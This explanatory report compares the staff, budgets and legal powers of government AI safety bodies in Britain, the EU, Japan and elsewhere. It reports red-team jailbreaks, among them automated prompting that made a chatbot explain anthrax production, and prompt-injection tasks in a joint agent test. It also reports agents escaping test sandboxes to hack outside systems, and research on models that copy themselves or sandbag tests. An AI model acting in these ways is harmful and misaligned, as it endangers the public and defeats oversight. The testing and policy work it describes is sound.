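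The two oldest figures come from parliamentary answers reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. One gives the figure of 14 researchers, and the technical team has grown about sevenfold from that number in three years. The other, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the figure of 200 officials, including teams working on regulation, national strategy and international relations, and 10 people who kept the government's register of AI risks. At least 15 other departments had their own teams for AI risks, but the minister who answered had no staff numbers for them. Britain therefore has a fairly good count for its main testing body but, like the United States, no published total for the whole government.

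### £66 million a year

The institute receives £66 million per financial year, according to its website. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article, or roughly six times CAISI's budget including its loan and eight or nine times the budget without it.

The Star also reports that the institute has £360 million in government funding, but does not give the period. That would last almost five and a half years at the current rate of spending, so it is probably a total for several years rather than an annual budget. The institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that is the value of a national program it shares with other researchers.

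In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, again without specifying the period it covers. The institute's annual budget will rise by about 60% if the money is spread over three years on top of existing funding, or nearly triple if it all arrives in one year. The money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The package also funds a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory and a £70 million center to find software vulnerabilities, which may compete with the institute for the same biologists and security engineers.

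### Pay and hiring

The institute publishes its pay bands in job advertisements, such as its *Expression of Interest* for researchers who want to work on controlling future AI agents.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
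| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance nearly doubles the pay of someone at the top level. It counts as salary, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base salary.

This pay is high for the civil service but very low for the AI industry. According to The Star, many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty." The pay isn't high by American government standards either. The top British rate was worth about $195,000 in May, almost exactly the maximum NIST offered an AI research scientist in late 2025, and the lowest British rate is well below NIST's minimum. Higher pay therefore can't explain why Britain has more than three times as many people.

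The size of the institute's budget explains much of its staffing. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million, or a quarter of the institute's annual funding. Most technical staff earn less, which leaves much of the budget for other staff and computing.

The hiring rules probably help too. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Unlike applicants for CAISSI's Frontier Assessment job, they don't have to prove experience of "customer service."

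However, foreign recruits may have trouble getting security clearances. The common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco could start testing a company's model soon after arriving but might wait years to read the most secret intelligence about who wants to misuse it. The institute can partly reduce this problem by pairing newcomers with colleagues from the intelligence agencies.

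The institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government." Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Other senior staff have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People who have worked at a company know what to ask it, but they may also be inclined to trust it, and some will want to work there again.

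Many of the institute's leaders changed in 2026. In August Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its director. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, left her full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but by November the careers page described him as a former chief scientist. Meanwhile, the government had scrapped the institute's parent department. CAISSI, which has about a third as many staff, went through similar upheaval and still had no permanent director in November.

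In October the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, but four, including one for research director, only invited expressions of interest. In November its careers page listed no open technical research jobs. The institute may take time to create new posts with the new money.

### Breaking safeguards and trying again

The institute has a red team for AI models. The Star describes a session in May 2026 in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

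The testers then tell the company which attacks worked. The company tries to fix the problem and reports back, and the testers can attack the new version. This takes a standing team, because an outside expert hired for a single test would leave before the fix was ready.

Repeating the tests also lets the institute measure whether safeguards are improving. It records how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still bypass every system somehow, and a few hours would do little to stop a determined criminal with the same skills. Better safeguards also mean more work for the testers, unless they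 can automate more of the attack.

The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, *Our 2025 year in review*, 2025). CAISI, with far fewer people, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. One model can go through several evaluations, so the two figures don't show which body is more productive.

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute already had a team and a set of tests ready, while officials in Washington were still deciding who should test such models.

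### Research that takes longer than a test

With 100 technical staff, the institute can also take on projects that don't depend on a release date. In one experiment, published in *Science* and involving more than 76,000 participants, researchers found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. In other projects, staff have looked for early signs that models can copy themselves, and for ways to detect a model that deliberately does badly on a test.

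The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, covers two years of test results. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The length of some hacking tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. These results are now a year old. When the government published them, it warned that they came from controlled tests and were not a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk.

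More recent work compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading companies' closed models. The AI Security Institute reports on its homepage that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use this gap to estimate roughly how long restricting a closed model might keep its abilities from spreading.

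The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running model tests, along with related tools. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world use them. A small institute in another country can start with working software instead of writing its own, so the work of Britain's staff also helps teams outside its headcount. The institute can also give more than £15 million in grants for outside research, but its staff have to choose among the thousands of proposals.

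### Who gets credit in the system cards

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a frontier model, describing its abilities, risks and tests. In July 2026, Transformer compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Although both companies are American, each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the American center had found.

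Poor access seems the weakest explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the American center since 2024, and Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The British testers may have had the models for longer, or early enough for their findings to go into the cards, but neither company has published a timetable that would show this.

The two bodies also look for different things. UK AISI has a red team that tries to break safeguards, so it produces findings that a company can list as vulnerabilities. CAISI puts more of its effort into measuring what models can do and assessing Chinese models. A careful measurement of a model's hacking ability might be as valuable as a red-team finding, but it wouldn't count as a vulnerability.

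Publicity may matter as well. The American center gives its findings to companies in confidence, and in June officials told it to pause its public reports. A company might therefore have fixed a flaw the center found without naming the center. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, but public credit is part of how it works with companies. Beaumont's review of 2025 says that joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

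The British institute is also bigger, with more people to attack each model. The cards are good evidence that its staff find real problems and that companies take them seriously, but weak evidence that the American staff found nothing. It would be better to compare how many confidential reports each body sent to the companies and how many of those led to a fix.

### A direct line to Downing Street

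Until September 2026 Leung was both the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She therefore advised on policy with first-hand knowledge of the test results. Nobody at CAISSI was in that position during the dispute over Fable. But the arrangement depended on one person doing two demanding jobs, and both jobs became vacant when she stepped back. The institute also reaches officials by working with the National Cyber Security Centre and by running exercises in which departments practice for an AI crisis.

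On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. He was citing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

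Burnham used the letter to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The letter probably didn't create that policy, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said in October that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency. The institute gave Burnham a technical judgment from officials who test the models themselves, so he did not have to rely on the companies' opinions, although he also spoke to Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend.

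The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee has found the institute harder to reach. In July it asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and jobs. The institute took almost two months to answer and then offered a date when Parliament was in recess, according to a letter of complaint from the committee's chair to de Zoete (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The change of directors in August may have contributed to the delay.

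### Costly tests and voluntary access

Even with £66 million a year, the institute can't test everything thoroughly. In a July 2026 briefing, it warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This is because a model with more computing power can work for longer or make more attempts.

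*The numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, and each attempt costs £100. With £1,000 the testers can run ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. With £10,000 they can run 100, and the chance is over 99%. A team with the smaller budget could easily report that the model had failed, while a criminal or a foreign government willing to spend £10,000 would almost certainly get in. Hiring more testers wouldn't fix this unless they also had money for computing.

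The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't stop a release or force a company to hand over a model. Its access agreements with the major developers are voluntary. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches," while The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret. In that case, the institute would be well placed to find weak safeguards but would struggle to work out why a model behaves badly.

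When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get legal powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This makes sense for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine, but works less well for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack, because the danger may exist before any particular regulator has a product to examine.

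Pressure to change the policy grew in 2026. Westminster Brief reported that in May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. This is a better argument for legal powers than for more testers, because image abuse is not among the main research areas the institute lists, and even a tester who had found the problem could not have blocked the release. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the chair of another committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

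Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary." A legal right to test models would protect the institute if a company stopped cooperating, but it could make companies more guarded about information they now share freely. Enforcing the right would take lawyers and investigators, whom a research institute has had little reason to hire.

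## The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and launched in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A few dozen officials therefore oversee the most capable models for all 27 EU countries.

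### Three counts of one office

In late July 2026, a Commission official said the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for the two units at about the same time, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures.

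In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Her numbers differ slightly from the official's. The safety unit may have lost a few people by late July, or Virkkunen may have counted some, such as trainees, whom the official left out.

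About half the office's staff work outside these two units. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four other units, covering robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health. The office also runs programs to get European companies using AI, including one for new applications in 14 industrial sectors. That work is more like an American chief AI officer's job than a model tester's.

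The safety unit's 38 people are the best match for dedicated frontier staff, because their job is to check how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Some lawyers in the regulation unit must work on the same companies, but that unit presumably also handles many of the Act's rules on copyright, chatbot labels and banned uses of AI. The number of dedicated staff is therefore probably between 38 and 72, and closer to 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which is about the size of either unit alone.

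| Date | Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office | Axel Voss, member of the European Parliament |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Press |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office | Virkkunen |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | Safety unit | Virkkunen |
| July 2026 | 145 | Whole office | Commission official |
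| July 2026 | 72 | Regulation and safety units | Commission official |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Expected contract posts in the two units | Commission |

Voss, who had helped negotiate the Act, gave the two earliest figures in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). He complained that the EU had promised 80 extra staff for the AI Act in December 2023 but seemed to be spreading them across the whole office. Since then, the office has gained about 60 people, and the number working on the Act has risen by about 42, if the 30 people Voss reported were in the same two units.

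In November 2025 the Commission wanted 53 more people to centralize enforcement and run a scheme for testing AI products under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 it was proposing 38, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. These are probably the "approximately 40" posts that Politis reported. If all 38 are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, whereas Voss wanted more than 200 there by the end of 2025.

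### Why hiring has been slow

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. That is a good salary in most of Europe, but well below the top British rate of about $195,000 and even further below what leading AI companies pay. The Commission's rigid pay scales give managers little room to offer exceptional candidates more.

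Applicants need EU citizenship, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British and American ones. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule required this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Many Europeans who qualify have moved to the United States, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

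Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the office for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute employed around 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It began with £100 million in funding, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

The posts planned for 2027 are contract jobs, not permanent civil service ones, which may put off people who would have to leave a secure position and move to Brussels. Applications closed on September 8 (Nair, 2026, *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*), but the Commission does not expect the posts to become available until 2027.

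Despite these problems, the safety unit has attracted some strong people. Its first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute.

Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser, who helps with testing models, closed in December 2024. Twenty months later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The safety unit had no head in autumn 2025, and the announcement does not indicate whether that post has since been filled.

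### Powers in force since August 2

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. In May, when officials were worried about Mythos, OpenAI had offered the Commission access, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. Britain's institute had already tested Mythos in April. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, and that agency supports the Commission.

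The Commission now has three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

- It can demand documents and information, such as technical reports and summaries of training data.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code.
- It can order a company to follow the rules or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

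It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum fine would be more than €9 billion.

The Commission also has an emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The US Commerce Department had no comparable law written for AI, so in June it had to use export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

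Officials still prefer to talk to companies first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with them "a first tool of choice" and says officials expect to hold more. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. This saves staff time, because officials can check the signatories against one set of commitments. Meta has not signed, so staff have to ask it for more information and judge its methods separately.

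The office has also gained work that has little to do with frontier models. It now enforces the rules on chatbot labels and banned practices for any AI product whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose a company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a European hospital's computers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) and the Act set out the procedure for the European Commission's response. The Commission can skip some steps, and it can use most of its powers before it formally opens a case.

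1. Technical staff discuss the incident with the company and ask for documents.
2. If that isn't enough, lawyers and engineers write a formal request for information. They have to read the reply closely enough to notice what is missing. A company that ignores the request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.
3. If the answers are still inadequate, or officials suspect a danger to the EU as a whole, they can test the model after consulting a board of member states. They write a decision that specifies the access they need and the deadline. They can ask for the same access as the company's own employees, and can make the company turn off any logging that would let it watch the tests.
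4. If outside experts will run the tests, staff check their security arrangements and their ties to AI companies, going back at least 12 months.
5. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
6. Staff give the company's outside lawyers and technical experts access to the case file. They have to settle disputes over which documents contain business secrets, and they may have to prepare censored versions.
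7. The Commission fines the company or closes the case. It can also accept a promise to reduce the danger and make that promise legally binding.

The Commission has five years from the end of the misconduct to impose a fine. Each request or other formal step restarts the five years, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

Model testing is only a small part of this procedure. The safety unit could find a serious problem in a week, but lawyers could then need a year or more to turn the finding into a fine that survives a court challenge. Hiring only AI researchers would therefore speed up the testing but not the rest of the case.

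### What the office has done since August

The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information," which Mätzler thought understated the request. Developers of the most advanced models also got questions about their duty to assess and reduce risks.

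Some press reports give the impression that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Nair dated the requests to August 29 and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

Virkkunen gave a narrower account in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received safety questions, but did not say which. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The article's figure of more than 30 refers to companies the Commission asked about copyright. Euractiv published the interview on August 26, so Nair's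 date for the first requests is also wrong.

Virkkunen gave a similar description to the Act's scientific panel on October 9. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The number of companies that received safety questions is not public, but only a few make models that advanced.

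If the regulation unit handles the copyright replies, its 34 people have roughly one company each, on top of their other work. The safety replies are probably fewer but harder to judge. For example, an engineer has to decide whether the test environment a company describes would stop a model from getting out.

The office's most important case so far concerns that problem. It covers the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and another incident from the summer, in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission before the public found out. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

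In September, before those requests became public, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

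By early December the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Four months without a formal case isn't unusually slow. Christoph notes that the Commission also took months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and that the early cases produced no fines in their first year. The team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

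The law may be a bigger obstacle here than the number of staff. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Officials could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. More engineers could help show what went wrong, but a court may have to settle what the exemption means.

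### The estimate of 160 staff

The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but doesn't give the calculation behind that finding.

The recommendation of 160 staff covers only supervision of general-purpose models, so it is better compared with the 72 people in the two enforcement units than with the whole office's 145. Those 72 are less than half the target, and the actual shortfall is larger because some of them do other work.

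With the posts planned for 2027, the two units would still be about 50 people short of the target. To reach it, they would have to add roughly 17 people a year from 2028 to 2030. They have grown faster than that since late 2024, so the target is realistic if funding continues.

Whether the office needs 160 people is harder to say. The answer depends on how many companies will make dangerous models in 2030, how closely officials will examine each one and how much of the work they can give to outsiders. An example with invented numbers, not Pour Demain's, shows how much these assumptions matter. If ten companies need close supervision by eight staff each, five open investigations take ten staff each, and 30 people handle smaller developers and management, the office needs 160 people. If contractors do half of the close supervision, it needs 120. If there are 15 companies instead of ten, and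 no contractors, it needs 200.

AI is also changing too fast for anyone to know what testing a model will involve in 2030. Better tools could let one person do the work of several, but more capable models could take far longer to test. Pour Demain also isn't neutral, since in November it joined other groups in an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

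The letter's argument for more technical staff is a good one, whatever the exact number. The Act's most demanding rules rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how a model performed in a test. An office that can't check those claims can punish a company for not reporting, but will have trouble noticing when a report is wrong.

### Contractors and the scientific panel

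Virkkunen gave the Commission's fullest answer to doubts about its capacity in her June reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. She provided the staff numbers and said that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, including the department's cybersecurity unit. She also said that requests for information and model access would become mandatory in August. Since then the Commission has asked for the extra posts in the 2027 budget.

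The AI Office also buys technical help. The European Commission has invited bids for an AI safety contract that partly covers testing the safety and security of AI agents. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally warn it about a dangerous model. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a public call for candidates, which could save weeks in an emergency.

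The panel's 60 members add much less capacity than 60 employees would. If each gave one day a week, which is probably optimistic, together they would equal 12 full-time staff. That much time from leading specialists would still be a big addition to a unit of 38, especially on subjects such as biological weapons, for which the office may need an expert only a few times a year.

The Commission could hire contractors, but Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some of the best may also have worked for the companies they would be testing, and the Commission has to consider those contracts when it judges their independence. Its own staff would still have to choose the contractor, decide what to test, and understand the results well enough to defend them against the company's lawyers.

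## National AI institutes in Asia and Canada

Several other governments have set up smaller AI institutes, most without the AI Office's legal powers. Those in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada belong to an international network of ten bodies, which also includes the American center, UK AISI, the AI Office and institutes in Australia, France and Kenya. India and China have organizations outside the network.

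### Japan's 31 people

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had 31 staff in April 2026, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute. That is about as many as the American center probably has, but the 31 include people who also hold posts at other bodies, such as the research institute RIKEN. If ten of them worked half-time for the institute and the rest full-time, it would have the equivalent of 26 full-time staff. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also part-time and is a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

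The institute is a secretariat inside the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), a government technology body. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organizations take part in its work, according to J-AISI (2026). Counting everyone involved would therefore give a total far higher than 31, but most of those people have other jobs.

The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI lacked the people and resources to build its own tests or run its own model evaluations. The institute used other organizations' work instead. The National Institute of Informatics created data for checking the safety of Japanese-language answers, which J-AISI then gave to other countries under its own name. Companies including NEC built an automatic testing tool under contract. Nobody at the institute was checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and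 money, and said the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

The Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute that it might help to supervise, so it had a reason to stress J-AISI's weaknesses. J-AISI had in fact run some of its own tests in an international exercise in early 2025, and it has since measured how well models write attack code. Out of 16 points, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 (Akinai, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

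Japan has put much more money into the institute. A supplementary budget gave it ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 (about $2.5 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used), and the next year's provided ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million). The larger sum isn't a normal annual budget, though, and some of it pays another research body to study robot safety.

Japan's AI safety institute has hired more slowly than planned. In December 2025, a draft government plan called for its staff of roughly 30 to double "immediately," according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. Four months later, the institute had 31. The Cabinet Office planned to reach 60 during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, while Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted 200, to match Britain.

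The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines and certification for particular industries, three on security and three on running the organization. The other two would deal with foreign institutes and study how people use AI. These 13 would bring the staff to 44, so the institute would have to hire 16 more to reach 60. It was looking mainly for researchers.

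### Staff and money in the other five countries

The figures for the other countries are older or less certain. South Korea planned for at least 30 staff when it founded its institute in 2024, though it may not have reached that number.

Singapore built its institute out of the Digital Trust Centre, which received a S$50 million setup grant in 2022. The grant would come to S$10 million a year, or about US$7.4 million, if spread over five years. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the think tank CFG, said it was unknown how much of the grant remained. Canada allocated CA$50 million over five years, an average of CA$10 million a year.

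| Country | Design | How a staff count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Secretariat inside IPA, with many agencies taking part | Includes people with second jobs; omits partners who build its tools |
| South Korea | Part of a government-funded research institute | Can omit colleagues elsewhere in the institute who help with tests |
| Singapore | Research center that took on the role of a safety institute | Can include researchers working on other kinds of digital trust |
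| Canada | Office inside the federal innovation department | Omits outside researchers who work on its grants |
| India | Small hub under the IT ministry, with universities doing much of the research | Depends on whether academics count |
| China | Association of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies | Depends on whether members' own staff count |

Canada's institute could support a good deal of research with a small staff, because it also funds projects by scientists elsewhere. But those scientists choose their work partly for its academic interest, and the government can't necessarily reassign them when a company releases an alarming model.

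A staff figure for India or China would need even more care. India's institute supports university projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents Chinese institutions in international discussions, and its members do their own research and testing. Counting only such a network's coordinators might give a handful, while counting every AI safety researcher at the member institutions could give hundreds. Neither number would show how many people the government could assign to an urgent test.

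### What a few dozen people choose to do

Small institutes tend to choose work that needs neither a large computing budget nor early access to models. J-AISI has written guides on evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing data and responding to incidents. Its guide to attacking systems includes a worked example on a system that looks up documents before answering, with the planning and reporting documents a company would need. Such a guide can help many companies without adding to the institute's workload.

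Institutes also commonly focus on local languages, because developers in California may test them poorly. In Japan, eight groups are building safety and security tests for generative AI used in the country, covering subjects such as bias, false information, leaks and AI agents. Nearly 500 people attended an event on the project in May 2026, so the institute's own staff are coordinating a much larger group.

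The institutes also compare methods with each other. In October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and South Korean institutes met for two days for the first technical workshop between the two. The South Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. The announcement afterward did not include a plan for joint work.

### A joint test of AI agents

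The network has published three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and all ten members except the United States took part. Britain led a part on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part in detail.

The testers gave two models the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. A third group of tasks was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't do real harm.

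Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people who knew the language checked the same records. The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one averaged 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both agents.

These pass rates reflect both how safe and how competent the agents were. In some tasks, an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools properly, even if it did no harm. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in one of these ways. Each model attempted the tasks only once per language, so small differences between languages mean little. The models are also now well over a year old.

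The automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and disagreed with them most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on an automated judge in those languages could easily approve an unsafe agent.

The report credits 70 people. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out what each institute did in both parts of the exercise and estimated how many of the 70 came from each institute.

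| Institute | People credited | Main contribution | Recorded as running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 | Checked scores, added measures and ran hacking tests | Yes |
| Singapore | 12 | Led the fraud and leaks part, ran its main tests | Yes |
| Britain | 11 | Led the hacking part | Yes |
| Canada | 9 | Farsi translation and scoring, analysis of hacking records | No |
| South Korea | 7 | Korean translation and scoring, tests of different settings and model sizes | Yes |
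| France | 6 | Contributed tasks, tried another model and another way of judging | Yes |
| AI Office | 4 | Ran hacking tests | Yes |
| Kenya | 4 | Wrote ten fraud tasks, Kiswahili translation and scoring | No |
| Japan | 3 | Japanese translation and scoring, checked English scores | No |

Most of these people presumably worked on the exercise only part-time, and some may have come from partner organizations, so the credits aren't staff counts. But they show that an institute can make a real contribution with three or four people. Sharing the work also let the group translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, which would have been hard for any one of the smaller institutes.

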